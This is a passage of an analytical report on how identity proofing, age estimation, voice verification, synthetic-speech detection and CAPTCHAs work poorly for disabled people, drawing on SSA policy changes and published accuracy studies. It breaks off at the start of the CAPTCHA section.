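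On 18 March 2025 the Social Security Administration announced stricter rules in *Social Security Strengthens Identity Proofing Requirements and Expedites Direct Deposit Changes* (2025). From 31 March, anyone who could not use its online account would have to visit an office to complete a benefit claim or change their bank details. They could start a claim by phone but not finish it. The agency also ended its 30-day hold on online changes of bank details and promised to process them in one business day. The hold had given account owners time to notice a theft, and it did not require a camera.

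An office visit is a serious obstacle for many disabled people. Oommen and Sharma cite an estimate that about 8 million older Americans have a condition or disability that makes travel difficult. The office may also be inaccessible. A participant described a terminal there with no braille or raised buttons, and an option for blind users that "doesn't change anything".

Within days, on 26 March, the agency exempted claims for disability insurance, Medicare and Supplemental Security Income, a benefit for people with low incomes, according to its notice *Social Security Updates Recently Announced Identity Proofing Requirements* (2025). It reasoned that staff have several other chances to verify a claimant's identity while deciding such a claim. It also postponed the start of the requirements to 14 April, but on that day it began accepting every type of claim by phone, according to ThinkAdvisor's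 *Social Security Flips Again on Phone Claims* (2025). Software now checks phone claims for suspicious patterns, and only people whose claims it flags have to prove their identity in person.

The rules for changing bank details remained stricter. From 28 April, people could again change them by phone if they first obtained a one-time PIN from their online account. In July the agency planned to require the PIN for four more phone services, including changing an address and obtaining a tax form. It estimated that this would send 3.4 million more people to its offices, Axios reported in *Trump administration rolls out new Social Security hurdles, then says they're optional* (2025). After protests, a spokesperson said that nobody would have to use the PIN for these services, Nextgov/FCW reported in *SSA to make planned ID checks for additional phone transactions ‘entirely optional’* (2025). That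 summer the agency also stated in a filing that it had dropped the PIN requirement for bank details, but its internal policy still imposed it, Government Executive (2025) reported.

According to the Social Security Administration's most recent official account, the notice *Agency Information Collection Activities* (31 March 2026), the stricter checks now apply only to changes of bank details. To make a change by phone, a caller has to sign in to their online account, generate an eight-digit PIN and read it to a member of staff. The PIN lasts three hours and callers can generate as many as they like, so the time limit should trouble few people. But opening an account requires the document picture and the selfie, so a blind person who cannot take them cannot use the phone route either.

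Someone who cannot complete the agency's camera checks can avoid them by asking their bank to make the change, or can go to an office. In cases of "dire need", staff can use a form to ask a manager for an exception. If the manager agrees, the caller answers the old security questions. The agency limits these exceptions because it considers the questions less effective against fraud.

The notice also contains estimates of how many people take each route in a year. About 529,000 use the PIN by phone and 26,000 try it and fail, a failure rate of roughly 5%. That rate excludes the 2.08 million people, 79% of everyone in the estimate, who drop out of the PIN process and change their details some other way. Many of them may find it easier to ask their bank, and the agency does not say how many are disabled.

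### Helpers, and whether accessibility is a form of security

People who need a benefit cannot easily give up when a check blocks them, so they find another way through it, usually with someone else's help. The participant at the inaccessible terminal brought a friend to read the screen and had to say their Social Security number aloud in a public office. Another relied on staff or volunteers she barely knew to fill in forms containing her number and address. One carried a passport and medical records to several appointments by public transport.

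Oommen and Sharma argue from such cases that accessibility is a security property. They say a check is not secure if disabled people can pass it only by giving their secrets to others, even if it is strong in theory. This reasoning holds at least for shared passwords, because someone who shares a password with a helper depends on the helper's honesty, however well the system resists strangers. The two people who told Lewis and Venkatasubramanian that they had switched off their logins had no protection left on those devices.

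There is less evidence that these workarounds lead to theft. Oommen and Sharma did not measure fraud against disabled people or compare those who use helpers with those who do not. Their examples of fraud include a Reddit user whose number leaked in a breach at the phone company AT&T, which was unrelated to accessibility. Another is a thief who diverted a property-tax benefit from a participant's friend, but it is not clear that an inaccessible check played any part. One participant gives false answers to security questions because the true ones appear in obituaries and public databases, but a sighted person would have the same reason to do so.

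Making an identity check accessible does not make it secure. A blind caller could answer Social Security's old phone questions alone, but so could a thief with stolen data. A more defensible, narrower claim is that an assessment of a check's security should include what disabled people have to do to pass it. If some of them have to share a password, the assessment should count that as a weakness, even if no theft has yet followed.

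Some services plan for users to have help. Companies House tells people that they can use another person's device and that family, friends or others they trust can support them through One Login. Official guidance covers what a helper may and may not do. But the software has no obvious way to enforce it, because the person's real face is in front of the camera whether the helper is guiding them or has taken over.

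US benefits have a more formal arrangement for people who cannot manage their own payments. A representative payee receives the money on their behalf, and an individual payee who wants to change the bank details by phone proves their own identity, according to the Social Security Administration. The beneficiary does not have to use a camera, and there is a record of who made the change. This arrangement does not suit a blind person who manages their own money and only needs someone to line up a photograph. Companies House recognises that some disabled people have no trusted individual who can support them. It has a team that can refer exceptional cases to its own document examiners, but it considers a referral only after giving the person detailed guidance and support to complete One Login.

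## Age checks that read a face or a pattern of behaviour

An age check only has to establish that someone is old enough, so it can work without a name or a document. Age verification takes a date of birth from a document or official record. Age estimation predicts an age from someone's face, voice or movements, and age inference predicts it from other facts, such as how they use an account. Estimation and inference should suit disabled people who have no photo ID, but an adult whom the software mistakes for a child usually has to show ID to correct the error.

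### Why the pass mark is higher than the legal age

In facial age estimation, a model trained on faces of known age estimates a person's age from features in a selfie, such as skin texture and bone structure. The Age Check Certification Scheme's *Age Assurance Technology Trial Part D* (2025) explains this method and describes the facial tests in a trial funded by the Australian government.

The estimates are too imprecise for a service to use the legal age as its cutoff. At an age limit of 16, software from six providers in the trial passed 15-year-olds in 73% of tests, excluding two providers with consistently poor results. Services therefore add a margin called a buffer. The Age Check Certification Scheme gives the example of a service for over-18s that accepts people with an estimated age of 21 or more, rejects those below 15 and asks everyone in between for further evidence.

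A simple model shows what this means for someone who looks young for their age:

estimated age = true age + bias + random error

Random error comes from things that change between pictures, such as lighting and expression. Bias is the average error when the same software estimates the same person's age many times. NIST showed both with frames from a phone video of a 58-year-old staff member. Each algorithm's estimates varied by a few years from frame to frame but stayed either above or below the true age.

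Suppose the random error in age estimates follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3 years, and a condition makes one 30-year-old's face look ten years younger to the software. This person's estimates average 20, so they reach a pass mark of 21 only when the random error adds at least a year, which happens about 37% of the time. A 30-year-old whose estimates are unbiased passes about 99.9% of the time.

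| Chance of passing | Mark at 18 | Mark at 21 | Mark at 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age 17, no bias | 37% | 9% | 0.4% |
| Age 18, no bias | 50% | 16% | 1% |
| Age 30, no bias | almost 100% | 99.9% | 95% |
| Age 30, looks ten years younger | 75% | 37% | 5% |

The ten-year bias is an assumption, but the random error is realistic for good software. Without the bias, the average error would be 2.4 years. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024), NIST's regularly updated test of such software, reports the same average for one of Cognitec's algorithms on arrest photographs of people aged 18 to 24. Some other algorithms were off by more than four years on average.

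A pass mark of 25 is plausible, since NIST already tests it under the name Challenge 25. The best algorithm in NIST's May 2026 results wrongly passed 1.7% of minors, according to Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains*. A service that raises its pass mark from 21 to 25 keeps out nearly all 17-year-olds, but most of the adults it newly turns away are young or look young.

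Retries let more young-looking adults pass, but also more children. If the random errors in each attempt were unrelated, three attempts at a mark of 21 would raise the young-looking 30-year-old's chance of passing to 75% and the 17-year-old's from 9% to 25%.

### Conditions that could shift apparent age

Software can be quite good at judging how old a face looks and still get the person's age wrong. *A new framework for facial age estimation in humans and AIs* explains that apparent age and real age do not match perfectly, partly because apparent age also reflects biological age, which is how much the body's function has declined over time.

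Down syndrome seems to be the only disability for which anyone has published a direct comparison. In the tests by Rondina and colleagues, ClarifAI placed 17 of 51 people aged 20 to 29 with Down syndrome in an age range below 20, against 2 of 25 people of the same age without it. Amazon's Rekognition did so for 15 of 51, against 3 of 25. (These counts come from the study's tables of true and predicted ages.)

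The overall accuracy figures do not show this difference. ClarifAI chose the right age range for 48% of the people with Down syndrome and 49% of the others, while Rekognition was right slightly more often for people with the syndrome. Many of the errors for other people placed an adult in the wrong adult age range, which matters much less to an age check. The samples are small, and both tools are general-purpose products, so the results do not give a failure rate for any age check now in use. The range below 20 also includes 18- and 19-year-olds, who are legally adults.

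Some evidence suggests that illness and surgery can shift an age estimate, though the evidence comes from medicine. The review *Skin aging* reports that a model called FaceAge overestimated cancer patients' ages by an average of 4.79 years. Another review, *Artificial Intelligence and Esthetics*, describes a study of 226 facelift patients whose estimated age was 3.5 years lower three months after surgery and 1.7 years lower after a year. Facelifts are meant to make people look younger, so reconstruction after an injury may have a different effect.

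Other conditions could plausibly affect age estimates too, but apparently no one has measured this. *Toward Fairness in AI for People with Disabilities* (2019) suggested that face analysis might work poorly for people with achondroplasia, the most common form of dwarfism, or a cleft lip or palate. An opinion essay, *The Faces Age Verification Cannot Read*, gives several other reasons adults might look like minors, including Williams syndrome (a genetic condition that often gives people full cheeks and a wide mouth), hormonal conditions that delay development, and childhood cancer treatment. It also lists burns, vitiligo and craniofacial conditions, for which it is hard to predict whether the software would overestimate or underestimate age.

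According to the essay, severe acne or medical treatment with anabolic steroids, for example, could make a minor look like an adult. A 15-year-old who looks five years older to the software has the same 37% chance of passing an age threshold of 21 as the 30-year-old in the example. In this case the error exposes a disabled or ill child to the material the check is supposed to block.

### What the official tests left out

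Neither NIST nor the Australian trial appears to have tested whether age estimation is less accurate for disabled people. Hanaoka and colleagues at NIST examined the effects of age, sex, region of birth, skin type, image quality and eyeglasses, using about eleven million photographs from visa applications, immigration offices, border crossings and arrests. The photographs came with ages and, in some cases, sex and country of birth, but NIST mentions no disability data. The evaluation also excludes live sessions in which a person can adjust their position and try again.

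The Age Assurance Technology Trial's *Technology Participant FAQs* lists accessibility for people with disabilities among the Australian trial's criteria. For facial estimation, however, the trial used interface tests to assess accessibility, checking whether the software supported assistive technology and several languages. Its accuracy analysis compared groups by age, gender and skin tone. An adult with Down syndrome could find such an app easy to use and still be wrongly told that they are too young.

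A good average can also hide poor results for a small group. If the software underestimated the age of one user in 1,000 by ten years, the average error would rise by less than 0.01 years. The trial had a similar problem with ethnicity. The Age Check Certification Scheme found that differences by skin tone were within its chosen fairness limits, but that its samples of First Nations users were too small. A Guardian analysis then found the software less accurate for people with Indigenous or south-east Asian backgrounds, according to Biometric Update's *Age assurance trial’s statement on bias called into question in data analysis*.

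One product in the trial, made by Needemand, classifies people as adults or children by how they move a hand, without using their face. The Age Check Certification Scheme says it avoids the biases of facial recognition. It could suit an adult with a young-looking face, but may misjudge someone with a tremor, a missing finger or a partly paralysed hand.

### Predicting age from account behaviour

Age inference does not require a camera. The Age Assurance Technology Trial's *Part E* lists school enrolment, financial transactions, use of a service, and settings that block adult content among the facts that age inference can use. A platform can combine such facts to predict a user's age and ask for further proof only when the prediction is uncertain or suggests that the user is a minor.

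Discord, a chat platform popular with gamers, adopted this approach in September 2026. *Discord launches age-adaptive design, says 90% of users won’t need active checks* (McConvey, 2026) reports that the platform uses signals from the account, and that a company called k-ID checks the minority of users who need confirmation. Discord's 90% figure covers all users together, so disabled adults could still make up a disproportionate share of the remaining 10%.

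OpenAI introduced age prediction in ChatGPT in January 2026. It listed signals including how long the account had existed, what times of day the person was active, their usage over time and the age they had given.

No published tests appear to measure how often these systems mistake adults with intellectual disabilities, or adults with unusual writing or interests, for minors. An adult with an intellectual disability may write in short, simple sentences, follow children's programmes and attend a school or college for longer than most people. A relative may manage their money or have left a content block on their phone. Any of these could make a model more likely to predict that the person is a minor. An autistic adult with an intense interest in a children's game might also be mistaken for a minor on a platform that takes interests into account.

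Other signals could correct the mistake. An account opened 15 years ago probably belongs to an adult, however they write. Account age won't help a disabled adult who has only just joined, or who has always used a parent's account.

Regulators are currently more worried about the opposite error, mistaking children for adults. In July 2026 the British regulator Ofcom expressed "serious doubts" about some inference models because they may miss significant numbers of children, according to Lewis Silkin's *Ofcom warns that tougher action is needed on age assurance* (2026). Ofcom also opened an investigation into whether one platform's checks are effective enough. If platforms respond by treating more uncertain cases as minors, more adults will have to prove their age.

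### After a wrong "minor" label

An adult whom the software labels a minor may lose an account, be blocked from a page or get a restricted version of the product, depending on the service. Their next step also varies. Among the vendors in the Australian trial, Luciditi asks for ID in borderline cases, Unissey refers people to human review or verification, and Needemand shows a message or invites them to try again. Seven vendors supported switching to ID verification.

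Adults who appeal an automated age decision can be sent to a face scan. When OpenAI launched its age prediction, it told adults wrongly placed in the under-18 version of ChatGPT that they could confirm their age with a selfie through Persona, an identity-checking company. This should work well for adults who look their age but whose writing led the model to underestimate it. It is much less likely to work for an adult with Down syndrome, whose age the face scan may also underestimate. Persona's age estimation product can fall back on ID, but then the person needs a document and has to photograph it.

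*The Faces Age Verification Cannot Read* argues that fallbacks often assume a disability that makes the automated check fail won't also prevent someone from using the alternative. Someone with an intellectual disability may be unable to upload an ID alone, and asking a carer for help is awkward when the site is pornographic. The essay also argues that disabled users have to hand over more sensitive data than others for the same access. Any adult who looks young has this problem, but a disabled adult may have it repeatedly and for life.

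To appeal, people also need to know that the software estimated their age. Only a few vendors in the trial clearly told users that it was estimating their age and not verifying it. Without that information, someone who fails may blame the lighting and keep taking selfies instead of appealing.

### The rules in the UK and Australia

In Britain, the Online Safety Act requires services that allow pornography to ensure that under-18s are "not normally able to encounter" it. Ticking a box to declare one's age is not enough. Ofcom accepts facial age estimation, credit card checks, mobile network checks, digital ID checks and digital identity wallets, according to *Assessing Age Assurance Technologies* (Lueks, Dreyer and colleagues, 2026). Ofcom's *Online Safety Industry Bulletin March 2026* (2026) reported that 77 of the 100 most popular pornography services had age checks by the end of January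 2026. The government also plans to ban under-16s from social media, according to Ofcom's *Use of Age Assurance Report 2026* (2026). The ban would extend age checks to many more people.

Ofcom's guidance from January 2025 requires age-check methods to be technically accurate, robust, reliable and fair. It treats accessibility as a principle for services to consider, meaning that a check should be easy to use and work for everyone. Services can choose from a list of accepted methods, but users have no choice of method if a service offers only one.

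Australia has barred under-16s from holding accounts on many social media platforms since 10 December 2025. According to Information Age's *Social media firms not required to check all Australians' ages*, platforms must take "reasonable steps" to enforce this, but do not have to test every user or meet a legally enforceable standard of accuracy. The lower age limit helps disabled adults. With a pass mark of 19, the 30-year-old who looks ten years younger would pass 63% of the time. Disabled teenagers fare worse. A 17-year-old who looks five years younger is old enough for an account, but would pass only about 1% of the time.

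The Australian guidance is more explicit about disability. It directs platforms to consider users "with diversity in appearance, abilities, and capacities", as quoted in *Social media age checks must be accessible* by CYDA, an organisation for young disabled Australians. In CYDA's summary, platforms should also offer accessible options beyond ID documents and test their checks with disabled people. Digital Policy Alert's *eSafety Commissioner adopted social media minimum age regulatory guidance* reports that platforms must tell users how to appeal. Biometric Update's *Australia clarifies online age check expectations with regulatory guidance* reports that the commissioner, Julie Inman Grant, recommends combining several measures, including "accessible and timely review mechanisms".

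The case for these checks is that children can easily lie about their age, and disabled children need protection as much as any others. The Australian Government's *Albanese Government releases Age Assurance Technology Trial findings* calls age checks effective but says there is "no one-size-fits-all solution". The Age Check Certification Scheme says that a buffer inevitably turns away some people who are old enough, so services need other methods to correct these mistakes.

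Offering other ways to check age is a good solution if they fail for different reasons. A bank or mobile network check, for example, does not depend on how old someone looks or whether they can take a selfie. But it requires an account in their own name, which an adult whose family manages their money and phone may not have.

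## Voice checks for people with atypical or machine-produced speech

A voice check needs neither a camera nor a document, so banks can offer one to customers who have trouble with face checks. But it can also reject people with unusual speech, for reasons that depend on what the software is checking. Speech recognition identifies the caller's words, for example to compare them with a passphrase. Speaker verification compares the caller's voice with an earlier recording of the customer. A synthetic-speech detector estimates whether a person or a machine produced the sound. A phone line may run all three on the same sentence, and callers may never learn which one rejected them.

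### Recognising the words

Developers usually measure the mistakes of speech recognition software with the word error rate:

word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + extra words) ÷ words in the correct text

Suppose the passphrase is "my voice is my password". If a caller who stutters repeats the first word and the software transcribes it twice, the transcript has one extra word for a five-word phrase, an error rate of 20%. A long pause can cause more errors. Software commonly detects the end of speech, a step called endpointing, by waiting for a short silence, and a stutter can hold up a word for longer than that. If the software stops recording before "my password", it misses two words and the error rate is 40%.

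*From User Perceptions to Technical Improvement* (2023) tested speech recognition on recordings of 91 people who stutter. The software made more mistakes than it does for the general public, especially with people who stuttered more. Tuning it greatly reduced word errors and endpointing errors, and brought the word error rate below 15%, the study's threshold for good enough, for most users. That may be enough for a voice assistant, but a passphrase leaves less room for error. If each word had an independent 15% chance of being wrong, a five-word phrase would be recognized correctly only 44% of the time. A well-designed passphrase check can do better, because it only has to score how well the sound fits words already on file.

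Dysarthria, which is slurred or slow speech caused by weak or poorly controlled muscles, changes the speech sounds themselves. Anuprabha, Gurugubelli and Vuppala (2025), in *Fairness in Dysarthric Speech Synthesis*, trained a speech recogniser on TORGO, a collection of recordings of people with cerebral palsy or motor neurone disease and of people without a speech disorder. Its word error rate was 53% for a speaker with mild dysarthria and close to 90% for both a speaker with moderate dysarthria and one with severe dysarthria. These figures are weak evidence about commercial software because the study had little training data and only one test speaker at each level, but they show how sharply recognition can worsen as speech becomes less clear.

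A speech-generating device speaks what its user types or selects, and it pronounces words clearly and the same way every time. The difficulty is speed, because a user can play a stored passphrase with one press, but if the check requires a random phrase, the user has to compose it during the call.

### Verifying the speaker

Speaker verification software compares two recordings much as face-matching software compares two pictures. Some systems accept any words, so people whose speech is hard to understand can use them. But a thief can replay a stolen recording more easily if the bank does not ask for a new phrase each time. Stuttering affects rhythm more than the sound of the voice, so it probably causes fewer problems in speaker verification than in word recognition, although pauses and repetitions leave less usable speech in a short recording.

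A voice that is unusual but stable could in principle work as well as any other, because the software compares it with an earlier recording of the same person. In *InterBias-SV*, Kamel, Dutta and colleagues (2026) ran 12 models on the TORGO recordings and found an average equal error rate of 31.8%. This is a poor result, but it is unclear how much dysarthria contributed. Five of the models were not specifically trained to tell speakers apart, which probably raised the average, and Kamel and colleagues warn that comparing results from different collections of speech cannot isolate the effect of a speech disorder.

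A bank could wrongly reject more callers from one group than another even if both groups had the same equal error rate. Each group's rate uses that group's own threshold, while a bank uses one threshold for everybody. If genuine callers and impostors with dysarthria both scored ten points lower than other people, the equal error rate would not change, but more of the genuine callers would fall below the bank's threshold.

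Verification can also be harder when a person's voice changes between the stored recording and the call. In another experiment by Kamel and colleagues, which used acted speech, the average equal error rate was 8.3% when both recordings were neutral and 19.1% when both were fearful. It reached 25.6% when the stored recording was neutral and the new one fearful. Illness and fatigue can also change a voice from day to day, but the experiment did not test them.

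Medical treatment can permanently change a voice. *Quantifying the effect of speech pathology on automatic and human speaker verification* (Halpern, Tienkamp and colleagues, 2024) used recordings of the same Dutch speakers before and after surgery for oral cancer. The more severely the surgery had affected a person's speech, the less well verification worked.

The experience of a bank customer with ataxia, a condition that impairs coordination, fits this pattern. In *Frustration With Voice Changes*, a post for the charity Ataxia UK, Beth (2023) says that she tried the bank's voice recognition twice without success and that the pitch and clarity of her voice are "constantly changing". She complained to the bank that anyone with a voice condition would have problems with the system and that disabled customers should have an alternative. Two failed attempts by one person cannot establish the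 cause, but a stored recording will always be out of date for someone whose voice keeps changing.

Vendors are more optimistic. Biometric Update's *Aculab voice biometrics system authenticates non-verbal speakers* reports on a 2021 blog post that Aculab published about its own product, VoiSentry. Reece Wheeler, who wrote the post, has cerebral palsy and limited speech. He says the software verified him "every single time", even when he made different noises to challenge it. Aculab says the software relies on the characteristics of the voice, so a user only has to be able to vocalise to some extent.

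Both accounts could be accurate, since Wheeler's voice may be unusual but steady, while Beth's varies. Biometric Update gives no figure for how often the software accepted somebody else. A system that accepts many different sounds from one person might also accept sounds from another. A useful test would need many speakers with different conditions, repeat calls over months, and impostors with similar speech.

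For users of speech-generating devices, the result depends on the voice they have chosen. Many people may use the same stock voice, so a bank could not use it to tell one customer from another. A synthetic copy of someone's own earlier voice is more distinctive. Anuprabha and colleagues made such copies for eight speakers with dysarthria from the TORGO dataset, using a program that needs only a few seconds of speech. A speaker-verification model then scored how similar each copy was to the original voice. The score for the most severely affected speakers was 85% as high as the score for people without a speech disorder. Such copies could therefore let their owners pass a voice check, but could also let a thief impersonate them.

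### What synthetic-speech detectors measure

Speaker verification offers little protection against a good imitation. In *Benchmarking and challenges in security and privacy for voice biometrics* (2021), a verification system had an equal error rate of 2.5% against ordinary impostors and over 50% against the most effective synthetic and converted voices. Banks that identify customers by voice therefore have a strong reason to add a detector for fake speech. In *The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection*, King (2025) points out that every detector will label some genuine speech as fake.

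Some of the cues that deepfake detectors use overlap with the signs of a speech disorder. In *Pitch Imperfect*, Warren, Olszewski and colleagues (2025) built a detector from six measurements of the voice, including pitch, jitter (small variations in pitch from one vibration of the vocal cords to the next) and shimmer (similar variations in loudness). Clinicians use the same measurements to diagnose disorders, and Warren and colleagues describe their approach as "treating deepfakes as speech pathologies or disorders".

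People with speech disorders generally have more jitter, which is small, rapid variation in vocal pitch. This could make a synthetic-speech detector more or less likely to flag them, depending on its training data. The detector may rate a hoarse voice as especially likely to be human if the synthetic voices it was trained on are unnaturally smooth, but as fake if they are unnaturally rough.

Deepfake speech detectors could also use breathing as a cue. *An Initial Study of Physiological Markers for Deepfake Speech Detection* (2026) is part of the research on such bodily signs. A detector that expects breaths at typical points in a sentence might misjudge someone who uses a ventilator or has to breathe in the middle of words.

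### The FairSSD test of stuttered speech

*FairSSD* (Yadav, Bhagtani and colleagues, 2024) reports the most detailed published test of detectors on stuttered speech. The researchers ran six detectors on 21,855 clips from podcasts featuring people who stutter, after removing clips with poor sound, background music or no speech. The stuttering consisted of drawn-out sounds, repeated syllables or words, stuttered pauses, and fillers such as "um".

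The detectors cover the main designs, with some using sound measurements that engineers chose in advance, some using a spectrogram (a picture of the frequencies in a sound over time) and some using the raw sound wave. All of them were trained on ASVspoof 2019, a standard collection of genuine and synthetic speech. On that collection's test recordings, whose speakers are not in the training set, the average equal error rate was 5.29%. When Yadav and colleagues replaced the genuine recordings with the stuttered clips and kept the same fakes, the average rose to 36.31%.

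Calculating an equal error rate means adjusting the threshold to suit the speech being tested. A bank or a social media platform has to choose its threshold beforehand, so the study also set three thresholds for each detector using the ASVspoof test recordings. The table gives the percentage of stuttered clips that each detector then labelled synthetic. If a bank blocked a caller because of such a label, that would be a false rejection.

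| Detector | Threshold where both error rates are equal | Threshold that flags 8% of genuine ASVspoof speech | Threshold that misses 8% of ASVspoof fakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSSDNet | 88.1% | 96.5% | 66.1% |
| Wav2Vec2-AASIST | 70.0% | 96.8% | 25.0% |
| Spec-ResNet | 96.4% | 95.6% | 97.8% |
| PS3DT | 52.0% | 53.1% | 50.7% |
| LFCC-GMMs | 97.3% | 98.5% | 94.1% |
| MFCC-ResNet | 87.4% | 83.4% | 92.2% |
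| Average | 81.9% | 87.3% | 71.0% |

Yadav and colleagues conclude that all six detectors are biased against people who stutter. However, besides differing in fluency, the podcast clips have different speakers and microphones from the ASVspoof recordings, and podcast producers edit and compress their sound. Any of these differences could cause a detector to make errors.

The study's other experiments help to separate these causes. Yadav and colleagues ran the same detectors on 28 partly overlapping sets of recordings from Common Voice to look for bias by gender, age and accent. Common Voice is a collection of volunteers' speech, presumably mostly fluent. The fakes were again the same. The next table compares the equal error rates, with averages for the Common Voice sets calculated from the published figures.

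| Detector | ASVspoof 2019 | Stuttered podcasts | Common Voice, lowest to highest set |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSSDNet | 1.6% | 34.1% | 38.3–60.7% |
| Wav2Vec2-AASIST | 0.2% | 18.2% | 1.9–18.6% |
| Spec-ResNet | 10.1% | 47.2% | 57.3–64.3% |
| PS3DT | 4.5% | 22.4% | 18.1–34.0% |
| LFCC-GMMs | 3.7% | 49.1% | 56.9–72.7% |
| MFCC-ResNet | 11.6% | 46.9% | 34.8–46.4% |
| Average of the six | 5.3% | 36.3% | 38.2–44.9% |

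On average, the detectors did worse on each of the 28 Common Voice sets than on the stuttered clips. TSSDNet, Spec-ResNet and LFCC-GMMs each did worse on all 28 sets, and PS3DT did worse on 23. The rise from 5.29% to 36.31% therefore mostly reflects detectors that fail on almost any recording unlike their training data. LFCC-GMMs, for example, labelled virtually all the Common Voice speech synthetic at every threshold.

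Wav2Vec2-AASIST is the exception, and its result matters most because it was the most accurate detector on both ASVspoof and Common Voice. Its equal error rate was 18.2% on the stuttered clips, compared with 3.9% for American men in their twenties. At the threshold where it misses 8% of fakes, it flagged 25% of the stuttered clips and 2.7% of these men's recordings. This is reasonable evidence that something about the stuttered clips makes a good detector less accurate. The cause could still be the podcast sound rather than the stuttering, and the equal error rate was just as high (18.6%) for women in their twenties with South Asian accents.

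A better test would compare stuttered and fluent clips from the same podcasts. Researchers could also add stutters to fluent recordings, as *ASTER* (2023) does to test speech recognition. That keeps the speaker and microphone the same, but it is less suitable for testing detectors, because an edited recording is no longer entirely genuine and a detector might be right to flag it.

### Newer detectors

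The survey *Voice Spoofing Countermeasures* (2022) found no published measurements of whether detectors treat different groups fairly. Researchers have since produced some, but recent studies mostly compare people by sex, age, accent or language. *SCDF* (Staněk, Srna and colleagues, 2025) tested five detectors on speech in five languages and compared results by sex, age and language. All 50 people recorded were practised speakers from the European Parliament, so the study provides little evidence about people whose speech is hard to understand.

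*Gender Fairness in Audio Deepfake Detection* (Fursule, Kshirsagar and Avila, 2026) compared only men and women, using a more recent ASVspoof collection. One established detector, AASIST, labelled 36% of the men's genuine recordings and 28% of the women's as fake. The best of the five systems mislabelled about 10% of the genuine recordings from each group. Even a 10% error rate would be a serious problem for a bank, because it would wrongly flag one genuine caller in ten before accounting for any effect of speech disorders.

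In *HCFD*, Akhtar, Girish and Singh (2026) tested fake-speech detectors on recordings of people with dysarthria, Alzheimer's disease or depression, in English and Chinese. They made the fakes by running each recording through seven neural codecs, which compress speech and then rebuild it. A version of the detector AASIST trained on standard codec-made fakes correctly classified only 37% of the English dysarthria clips, worse than random guessing between real and fake.

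That accuracy figure counts both genuine speech labelled fake and fakes labelled genuine, so it does not show that the detector mistook disabled people for machines. If the test included all seven fakes for each genuine recording, at least four-fifths of the detector's mistakes must have been missed fakes. In that case, the main danger to people with dysarthria would be that criminals could imitate them without being caught. Training on disordered speech helped a great deal. A new detector that Akhtar and colleagues designed and trained this way correctly classified about 97% of the English dysarthria clips.

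Video detectors raise a related problem because some rely on mouth movement. *When Stillness Looks Fake* (2026) examined genuine clips of people who were not speaking, which detectors had wrongly flagged as fake. After the researchers added exaggerated mouth movement, one detector accepted 73% of the clips, compared with 24% of clips that had only been shortened. The figures for a second detector were 32% and 2.5%, but a third showed almost no difference.

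Someone using a speech-generating device on a video call may keep their mouth still while the device plays their words, and facial paralysis can have a similar effect. Such detectors might flag these people too, although the test did not include a still mouth with a device's voice.

### When the voice really is synthetic

Synthetic voices helped disabled people long before banks began to worry about them. According to King, the term "voice cloning" probably comes from researchers who made personal synthetic voices for people with motor neurone disease, which gradually takes away the ability to speak. They can record their voice early in the disease and later use the synthetic copy in a speech-generating device.

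Suppose someone who speaks through a device that uses a copy of their own voice phones their bank. The device pronounces the passphrase perfectly, and the copy may be close enough to pass speaker verification. A synthetic-speech detector then labels the voice synthetic, and the bank ends the call. The label is correct, so a more accurate detector would only block this customer more reliably. A standard test would count the call as a correctly detected fake, so the problem would not show up in the detector's error rates.

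The mistake is to treat "synthetic" as meaning "fraudulent". A detector can estimate how someone produced a sound, but the bank needs to know whether the account holder chose the words. Software that converts unclear speech into a clearer voice would create the same difficulty. Social media labels would too, because a label saying that AI generated the voice in a disabled person's video could be accurate and still lead viewers to think the words are not the person's own.

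A bank could switch off the detector for customers who register a speech device, but then a thief with a few seconds of an old recording could copy a customer's voice, and the bank could not tell the two apart by sound. A voice is weak evidence of identity for these customers, so the bank needs another check, such as a passcode or a sign-in through its app. Someone who controls a device with their eyes would need a method that works with that device and allows enough time.

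### Reading a prompt to prove consent

Companies that sell voice-cloning tools have to prevent people from copying a voice without permission. One method is to have the voice's owner read a prompt aloud. The software can then check that the words match the prompt and that the voice matches the recordings submitted for cloning. Using a new prompt each time makes it harder to present an old recording as proof of consent.

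Voice-cloning checks that require a person to read a prompt aloud work badly for some of the people who most need a copy of their voice. Someone who has already lost their speech cannot read the prompt aloud, even if they have hours of old voicemails and family videos. Someone with dysarthria may be able to read it, but the software may not recognise the words, and the voice may no longer match recordings from before the illness. A time limit is another obstacle for people who stutter or speak slowly.

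Recording early avoids the problem for people who know that their speech will deteriorate, but it does not help someone who loses their speech suddenly, for example after a stroke. They need a way to give consent without speaking, such as typing it on their device during a video call with a member of staff who has checked their identity. Relatives often hold the old recordings and may make the request. An abusive relative who wanted to copy the voice could make the same request, which is one reason for staff to deal with the person directly.

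A copy of someone's voice may also not sound the way they want. Anuprabha and colleagues copied the voices of people with moderate or severe dysarthria, and the copies were clearer than the speakers' own speech. Many people would welcome this, but someone who wants to sound as they do now might not.

### Phone systems that end the call

Automated phone systems can exclude people before any voice check begins. If a menu hangs up after waiting five seconds for a spoken answer, a caller who types ten words a minute into a speech device has time for less than one word. The system may also treat the caller's silence while composing an answer as a dropped line. Stored phrases help with predictable questions, and the keypad helps people who can press the keys in time.

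Relay services put an operator between the caller and the bank. In a text relay call, the caller types, and the operator reads the words aloud and types back the reply. In a speech-to-speech call, the operator repeats what a person with unclear speech has said. Speaker verification cannot work in a text relay call because the bank hears the operator's voice. Security questions can work, but the caller has to reveal the answers to the operator as well as the bank.

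Transferring the call to a person does not always solve the problem. Staff who answer a relay call hear a stranger, an unfamiliar introduction and long gaps, and may hang up because it sounds like a sales call or a scam. A device's synthetic voice can arouse the same suspicion. Studies cited by Warren and colleagues found that listeners use pace, accent and breaks in fluency to help decide whether a voice is fake. Staff therefore need to know what relay and device calls sound like, and need a way to check the caller's identity without relying on the voice.

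## CAPTCHAs, bot detection and proof of being human

A website uses a CAPTCHA to check that a visitor is a person, because programs can create thousands of accounts, buy up concert tickets or copy everything the site publishes. Unlike a bank that checks a face or a voice, the site does not need to identify the visitor. Site owners first used puzzles. Later methods score how visitors behave, check their devices, or rely on credentials that certify the holder as human. Each method requires a different sign that the visitor is human, one that some disabled people cannot show.

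### Picture and sound puzzles

The original CAPTCHA shows a picture of distorted letters, which the visitor must type correctly. A screen reader cannot read letters in a picture. Web designers normally attach a text description to a picture for this reason, but a CAPTCHA's description would contain the answer, and any program could read it too.

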